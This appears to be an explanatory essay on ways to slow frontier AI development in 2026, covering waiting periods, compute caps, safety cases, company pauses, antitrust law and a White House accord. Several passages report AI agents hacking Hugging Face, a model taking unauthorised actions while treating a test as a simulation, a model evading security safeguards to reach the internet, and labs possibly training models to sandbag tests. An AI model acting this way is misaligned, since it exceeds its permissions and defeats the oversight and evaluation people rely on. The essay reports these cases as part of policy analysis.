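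Adding more models doesn't add much delay either, if each is a smaller step. Suppose the lab made the same progress through twelve models, each speeding up research by a factor of 1.4. The twelve 14-day waits would delay it by about 49 days, rather than the full 168 days of waiting. The delay depends mainly on how much faster research becomes overall. This calculation holds as long as each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. If several models appear within one wait, the lab has to use a model several generations old, and the rule delays it more.

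In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that labs file a *hash* (a short code computed from a file's exact contents) of each model version, so that an auditor can check when its waiting period began. Staff could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The minimum wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

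A lab might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a new model. annawang would therefore compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small gains add up until the rule applies. But a hash doesn't show what staff did with the model, so auditors would have to examine the model's activity to catch capability research passed off as safety testing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls this kind of checking feasible with some trial and error.

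The same proposal includes a much longer lag, under which labs could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow a lab most if AI progress became very fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to slow labs only a little.

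### A research compute cap

A *research compute cap* limits the computing power a company may spend on research that makes AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect from recursive self-improvement. Unlike a waiting period, which only keeps the newest model from researchers, a cap also leaves them with fewer chips for experiments and training.

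Larsen and Dean would enforce the cap in three steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips.
2. AI tools and human reviewers classify each job as capability research or something else.
3. The company publishes how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

In one example of reallocation, a company starts out spending 64% of its computing power on capability research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. Capability research then falls to 19%, while customers get 51% and other research gets 11%. Most of the freed computing power therefore goes to customers instead of safety, which at least keeps money coming in.

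A company could cheat by leaving chips out of the log or lying about what the chips are used for. It could also get training data through its customers, for instance by buying data that an outside firm generated with paid access to the company's model. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying such data and from training on customers' conversations.

Telling safety research from capability research is harder because much of the work serves both purposes. The group would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from research done with the computing power they set aside for safety. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be funding research and giving the findings to its competitors. But researchers might avoid experiments that would reveal valuable code, which could make their work less relevant to the systems it is meant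 to make safe. The group suggests starting with 5% of a company's computing power and raising the share to about 25% if the arrangement works.

A cap set as a percentage also gets looser as companies buy more chips. If a lab's total computing power grows by 180% a year, a lab that cuts capability research from 64% to 15% of that total will use as much for it as before within 17 months. A limit based on the lab's current computing power would avoid this.

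More safety research doesn't have to mean less capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take computing power for safety either from customers or from capability research. Only the second choice delays new capabilities. Taking it from customers and doing most of the safety work early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That was within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cut capability research. This result doesn't show whether long delays help, because Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every new capability. In his model of three racing labs, slowing all three down a lot lowered the chance of catastrophe far more.

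### Thresholds and safety cases

A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under a threshold rule, a lab can keep improving its models until one reaches a set level of capability. The lab must then stop training or using that model until assessors accept a safety case for it. This could cause no delay if the lab has a good argument ready, or a delay of years if nobody can write one.

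Assessors need to see much of what staff see to judge the case. *Embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company with access similar to its employees', could test unreleased models and check whether safeguards work as described. A lab might train a model to do badly on capability tests so that it seems to fall below the threshold. Evaluators could try to expose this by training the model further on the same tasks, which should bring out hidden ability. Detecting a company that wore down its assessors would be harder.

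Amodei thinks thresholds are more promising than compute caps, but the AI Futures Project disagrees. The best argument for thresholds is that they slow a lab when the danger is high. A constant cap adds most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, but extra time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and the models can help more with safety research. Thresholds also give a lab a reason to use safer methods, such as monitoring its agents closely or choosing designs whose reasoning people can read, if that helps it pass.

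Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval, so companies would probably carry on as before with official backing. The rule could also take effect too late, so that developers would find out how well they can slow down only when the danger was imminent.

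Westover adds that a dangerous model can do harm even if its developer never uses it, because someone may steal it or the methods behind it. A rule about deployment would miss that danger unless assessors also examined the lab's security. Labs might also run fewer risky tests if a bad result could block a model's deployment, which would leave everyone less informed.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to judge how risky AI is from the ability to restrain its development. A threshold requires both abilities. A cap depends less on judging risk, though someone still has to choose the percentage.

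Current evidence favours caps on this point. METR's staff had unusually good access to Anthropic, yet they could say only that it was plausible that its models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A rule triggered only by a clear crossing would probably start late. Even a clear limit on risk would be hard to apply. The AI Futures Project gives the example of allowing each company a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. It acknowledges that this is enormously high compared with aviation, where the American limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour, and that companies might still struggle to show they meet it.

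The group nevertheless considers risk limits the best system in the long run, if assessors become good enough to run it. Westover wants a cap or a six-month lag as a stopgap while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. Clear numerical limits are also harder to bend in favour of one company, because a biased assessor can always claim to have made an honest judgement. However, a cap may slow harmless research, which will be harder to justify once assessors can tell which research is dangerous.

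Limits on computing power can also be combined with thresholds. IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers or developing new applications. This avoids slowing research before there is a clear reason to, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has exceeded the threshold.

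### Holding back public release

A lab that withholds a new model from the public delays harms such as dangerous chatbot replies, but it can still use the model to build the next one. Compliance is easy to check because anyone can see whether the model is on sale, though a lab could still give selected partners access.

Withholding a model from the public might even speed up a lab's research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a public launch takes a lot of work, including building safeguards, dealing with lawyers and teaching the model tasks such as designing slides. A lab that skips the launch can put that effort into research. It also gives up sales, which could eventually limit how many chips it can afford. But Patel expects the leading lab to care more about reaching superintelligence first.

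Patel therefore wants to bar labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous for recursive self-improvement, since a lab that can't catch it helping someone make a biological weapon can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging its successor. The rule would also keep voters and governments informed about what the labs have.

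The two dangers overlap less than Patel suggests. A lab can choose who uses a model internally and watch them closely, but a public model has to withstand determined criminals. A model could therefore be safe enough for a few trusted researchers but not for public release. Releasing a model also helps competitors, who can train their own models on its answers. Patel would let companies make the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, but competitors could still train on its other answers.

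### The forecasts behind the delays

The modelled delays depend on how fast AI would progress without them. The AI Futures Project's model estimates when AI will automate coding and how much this will speed up AI research. At first, it based the coding estimate on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

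It isn't clear how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company could do without human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of forecasting from task length and prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading labs. That speedup is closer to what they want to forecast, but programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's 2025 trial showed.

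METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before caused a much bigger change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now all expect full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong, so its delay estimates are more reliable for distinguishing a delay of days from one of months than a delay of 126 days from one of 150.

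Some other forecasts predict slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modified the AI Futures Project's approach by separating two kinds of research judgement. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a larger scale, which a computer can check fairly easily. The other is knowing whether a better score makes an AI system more useful in the real world, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts that AI will begin to outperform top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If it improves at the second kind only one-sixth as fast, the predicted date is February 2029.

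METR's recent tests give the slower forecast some support. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the one-sixth figure is an assumption, and Mowshowitz writes in his summary of METR's work at Anthropic that its staff saw no bottleneck there that would stop research from accelerating further.

A waiting period would probably delay AI less in the slower forecast, because a lab loses little by using old models if new ones speed up research only a little. But people would already have more time to prepare in that forecast.

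### Compute overhang

A compute overhang, one of the dangers Bostrom lists for a pause, could develop as follows:

1. A rule stops labs from training stronger models, but factories keep making chips and companies keep building data centres.
2. If a lab's computing power grows by 180% a year, it has nearly eight times as much after two years.
3. The rule ends, and the lab can use all of it for training and research at once.
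4. Capability quickly rises to a level that would normally have taken several generations of models, so people have less time to study the models in between.

The lasting delay from a pause depends on what else stops during it. Suppose computing power and better algorithms contribute equally to progress, as in Cotra's simplified calculation, and a two-year pause stops all of a lab's work on algorithms. Once the lab catches up on computing power, it is still two years behind on algorithms, and so about one year behind overall. If researchers had kept improving algorithms during the pause and only needed the chips to use them, the lasting delay could be close to zero.

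The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to "dry tinder" that could cause very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. It worries less about restrictions within one country, which it expects to be shorter. Chips don't have to be idle to have this effect. Under a research compute cap, many would be serving customers, and a lab could move them back to research when the cap ended.

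A pause could also reduce the number of new chips. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investment has driven much of AI's recent progress and that a pause would frighten investors away, leaving progress to depend mainly on the gradual improvement of chips. wolajacy opposes a pause for this reason, because humanity might then never build superintelligence. But the loss of investment would also weaken the overhang argument, because companies couldn't buy eight times as many chips without it.

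A complete halt that cut off companies' income would make a collapse in investment more likely, while a cap that let them keep selling AI would protect investment and so allow more chips to build up. Both predictions are untested because there has never been an industry-wide pause.

Governments could limit a rebound by lifting restrictions gradually. For example, they could raise a cap from 15% to 20%, measure what the next models can do, and raise it again only if the results were acceptable. Even a full rebound wouldn't erase the safety research done during the pause. But if Amodei is right that researchers learn most from highly capable models, they would also need time to study the new models, and a sudden jump would leave them little.

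## Whether one company can slow down alone

A lab can postpone a training run or keep a new model away from its researchers without a law or treaty. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in 2026 without either. But a company that acts alone bears all the losses from the delay, and how much the world gains depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

### What the company loses and what the world gains

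A company that stops training new models can keep selling its old ones, so it may lose little revenue at first. Its losses grow as customers move to rivals with better models, and researchers who want to work on the strongest systems may leave. It also loses influence, because governments and other labs take less notice of a company that has fallen behind.

A dispute over military contracts gives some idea of these costs, although it wasn't about speed. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the president then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company said the government's measures would cut its revenue that year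 by billions of dollars. The department still got AI for its classified networks through agreements, announced in May, with eight other technology companies, including OpenAI and Google.

A company that pauses alone can delay the first dangerous AI by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of its closest rival and both advance at the same speed. If the leader stops all capability research for six weeks, the first dangerous AI arrives six weeks later. If the leader stops for six months or a year, the first dangerous AI arrives only three months later, because the rival builds it.

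That limit is approximate. Rivals learn from the leader's products and can train their own models on its models' answers, so they may slow down somewhat when the leader stops. But they may speed up if the leader's customers and investors move to them.

A long pause could make the world less safe if a more careless lab took the lead. A reader of StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay imagines an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and 60% if another lab does. Suppose also that safety research halves the risk each year. If Anthropic pauses for just under three months and still gets there first, the risk falls from 20% to about 17%. If it pauses for a year and the other lab gets there first, the risk rises to about 34%. But if the other lab is equally careful, a year's pause also lowers the risk to about 17%.

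The case against a long pause therefore depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, and a company is a poor judge of that. If every lab believes it is more careful than the others, none will pause for long.

### Anthropic's argument in June

Anthropic made a similar argument in *When AI Builds Itself*, a report published on 4 June 2026. The company warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and called on the leading labs to slow down or pause together. It wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with some way to verify that they had stopped.

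The timing made people suspicious. As Fudan University notes, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public three days earlier, and it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days later. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, questioned whether the company wanted to freeze the competition to protect its own position.

The new models were consistent with Anthropic's argument, because the company had proposed stopping only if others did too. But the conditions were so demanding that Anthropic gave up nothing at the time by making the offer. The argument also doesn't account for the possibility that a short pause by one lab would show others that they can manage one too.

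### Promises to stop, and how companies changed them

AI companies have delayed releasing models before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, after more safety work. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to customers the following March, when Claude was no longer so far ahead of publicly available models. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the public race to build chatbots by a few months, but OpenAI started it anyway and gained a large head start with customers.

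In September 2023 Anthropic made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and required stricter safeguards at each level. If its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, the company would pause training until the safeguards caught up. That December OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, under which it would stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" even with safeguards.

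The leading labs later made their promises depend on what their rivals did. Under its 2025 policy, Google DeepMind might adopt its own safeguards only if other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI made a similar exception that April. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Under the third version of its policy, the company must delay development if it can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only as long as it is ahead of its rivals. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that it made little sense to promise to stop alone while competitors continued.

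Anthropic's new rule is consistent with the calculation above, since a pause longer than the lead gains no further time. It also resembles the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader stops until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. But if two labs adopted the rule, the leader would wait until the other caught up, and then both could continue because neither would be ahead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead and whether its argument about risk is strong.

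These policies were useful even though companies weakened them. Some supporters had hoped that lawmakers would find it easier to require a practice once several companies had adopted it. That has happened to a limited extent in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires transparency about safety protocols. But the law does not restore the promise to pause, and the history of these policies gives little reason to expect a company to keep such a promise once doing so would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

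### Keeping a hacking model from the public

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026 is a better example of what one company can do while it has a lead. In April it announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. By June about 150 organisations had access, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

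In October, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei believes that by waiting, the company gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that its safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them, and that competitors sometimes used the safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic.

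The people defending computer systems benefited from this delay whether or not other labs slowed down, as long as attackers lacked an equally good model. That advantage lasted about six months from the April announcement. By October, according to Anthropic, a Chinese model called GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security holes. The delay probably reduced a present harm, but it did little to slow capability growth, because Anthropic could still use the model for its own research.

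### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Both companies also paused some training that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents behind that decision, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model kept treating the test as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

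The companies used the time partly to build better monitoring. OpenAI's new tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and stop the work automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, then alerts a person. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

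In September the companies' leaders began to talk about slowing down before an accident. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to a voluntary slowdown with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position gives up less by slowing its research, because it can use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

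Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In it he explained why the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind about slowing down. Amodei proposed three steps, which labs and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of its employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
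3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and left the rest to joint action. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay and Demis Hassabis supported it more cautiously, but the White House pushed back.

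OpenAI went further than Anthropic that month. It paused training of its most advanced models after one of its own internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 28 September it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

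These decisions show that a leading lab can pause without going out of business. They are weaker evidence that it will pause before something goes wrong, because most of the pauses came after the company had discovered an incident.

### Outside evaluators with staff access

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve a problem with the companies' own safety reports. Anthropic's reports are hundreds of pages long, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, considers this an important concession, because a long report can still leave out what matters.

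Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

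In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that this will work. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the government can impose severe fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. He thinks the evaluators would probably end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

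METR's work at Anthropic partly supports each side. Its staff published inconvenient conclusions about how fast the company's research was accelerating, which evaluators captured by the company would probably have softened. But Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence, and METR had no power to make the company slow down. An evaluator can warn the public about a danger, but acting on the warning takes a regulator or managers who are willing to listen.

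More broadly, Karpf complains that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, with rules that suit Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The charge of self-regulation is only partly fair, since Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab, and in November he proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous models. But until such a law exists, Anthropic decides how much outsiders can see and what to do about their findings.

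### Anthropic's measures in November

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised this way. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to align the model better and protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

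*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the delay among several measures, some firmer than others.

| Measure at Anthropic | Status | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Access for embedded evaluators | Commitment, already in effect | No end date |
| Delay to pretraining | Decision, already in effect | January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
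| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | Decision, already in effect | When the software that detects misuse improves |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones | Experiment | No end date; the wait may grow longer |
| Transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security | Under way | No end date |

Amodei calls the measures first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". For now, the company can change any of them when it likes, as it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy.

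Transferring staff may be the measure that sets Anthropic back the most. The company had already moved dozens of people out of its main capability teams in recent months, and the new group includes several of its most senior capability researchers. Anthropic cannot easily hire replacements for them, and they will continue working on safety after the six weeks end. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses it found in its own computer systems. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company is replacing some outside software with its own code to make its models harder to steal.

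Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That reasonably describes the commercial cost of releasing the next model six weeks late, but it greatly overstates the effect on dangerous capabilities, which the AI Futures Project expects to be delayed by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic continued it while AI research accelerated, and he values it partly as practice for longer waits.

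Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake delay after such a public announcement. Evaluators with access to the company's plans and computing records could check whether the delay was real, and doing so would be a good early test of their independence.

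### How OpenAI and investors responded

OpenAI answered within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They wrote that labs should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive level of capability, and that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, identifies that step as the September pause.

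OpenAI's statement is some evidence that rivals will match a company that slows down, at least in words. It is not evidence that Anthropic's delay caused OpenAI to slow down, because OpenAI paused first. Neither company promised to wait for the other.

Investors seemed untroubled by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) links the rise to the news. One day's trading can't show what investors were thinking. They may have considered the delay too short to matter, or welcomed a sign that the company was trying to avoid a costly accident. The rise weakens the claim that shareholders will punish any caution, but they might react very differently to a pause that made Anthropic lose its lead.

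### Whether safety-minded staff should stay

The AI Futures Project, which would prefer a pause, supports several of Anthropic's measures but thinks they are far too small. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short of what the situation requires. In his view, Anthropic looks good to people who think alignment mostly needs competent, careful work, but much worse to those who think the problem is harder than that.

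Amodei writes that a complete halt is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That promise is difficult to rely on because he names no test result or level of risk that would make the company stop, whereas the 2023 policy at least tied a pause to stated conditions.

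In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio drew a more drastic conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging staff who care about safety to quit. His advice, like Amodei's race to the top, relies on the choices of individual researchers. If many refused to work at any frontier lab, the labs would have a stronger reason to change and might also progress more slowly.

But if only a few of the most cautious people left the labs, their colleagues would probably carry on with less internal opposition. The effect would also depend on their jobs. A pretraining researcher who resigns, as Jacob Coxon did, takes some effort away from capability research, while an alignment researcher who resigns may slow the work that makes the next model safer, unless they can continue it elsewhere. Much of that work is easier with access to the strongest models, which few people outside the labs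 have.

Amodei maintains that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards only while it is at the frontier, which is also a reason for its safety staff to stay. The events of 2026 don't settle whether they should. Coxon's public resignation came before Amodei's September essay and added to the pressure on both companies. But people who had stayed at Anthropic were there to carry out the November measures.

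## Slowing all American developers by agreement or law

A lab that slows down alone can lose its lead to a rival. If all American labs slowed down together, they could keep their relative positions, and the delay could last longer than any one company's lead, at least until foreign labs caught up. The labs could agree to slow down, though this might break competition law, or the government could require it if officials were willing.

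### What competition law allows

The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Courts treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including plain agreements to fix prices or limit output.

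The law clearly allows a lab to slow down for its own reasons and several labs to ask jointly for regulation. It also allows labs to match each other's restraint, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. It is much less clear how a court would treat an agreement to slow research. Such an agreement would leave customers with less than competition would have given them, just as an agreement to limit output would, but the labs could argue that customers get a safer product in return.

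Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

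Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies colluded, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the heads of the other three labs publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

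The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and praising a rival's essay is not clearly a promise to follow its recommendations. But the threat of a lawsuit alone may discourage talks between labs, because a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused.

### The exemption

Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

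Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request, for an exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let labs discuss how their agents escaped from tests, but might not let them agree to train the next models more slowly.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but that guidance from the authorities would help. For example, the Justice Department can issue a *business review letter* to tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, said competition authorities have neither the mandate nor the expertise to weigh competition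 against safety. The Chamber is a business lobby, but one of its experts wanted the government to regulate AI in advance because the major developers had shown they would not put safety first.

Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. That is probably right for sharing test results or security techniques. A joint slowdown would be legally riskier, since a business review letter states only the department's own intentions and doesn't stop private customers from suing, as the four subscribers did. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption. It could also avoid it by ordering every lab to slow down, because the labs would then be following a law instead of an agreement with each other.

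An exemption looked unlikely in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition.

### What the labs' employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI research done by AI might advance faster than people can understand and control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted this effort because, they said, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

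The signatories included junior staff and safety researchers, but also Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

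Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training unilaterally. But those pauses were short and mostly followed accidents, so he may still be right that no developer would pause for long on its own.

The AI Futures Project responded a week later with proposals for American law. It maintains that the government could require pacing immediately, with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective. The subscribers' lawyers cite the statement as an early sign of the alleged collusion.

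President Trump was hostile to the wider campaign for limits. In September, he said efforts to restrict AI were part of a "conspiracy", then said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar".

### What the government has done

Federal policy has done more to discourage state regulation than to slow AI. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, with no federal law to replace the state rules. The attempt failed, and Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have nonetheless passed laws requiring transparency from developers.

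Trump also signed an executive order on AI in 2026 that Amodei welcomed as a small step towards a larger government role. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and make testing mandatory for the most serious risks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Its title uses the president's preferred name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

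1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

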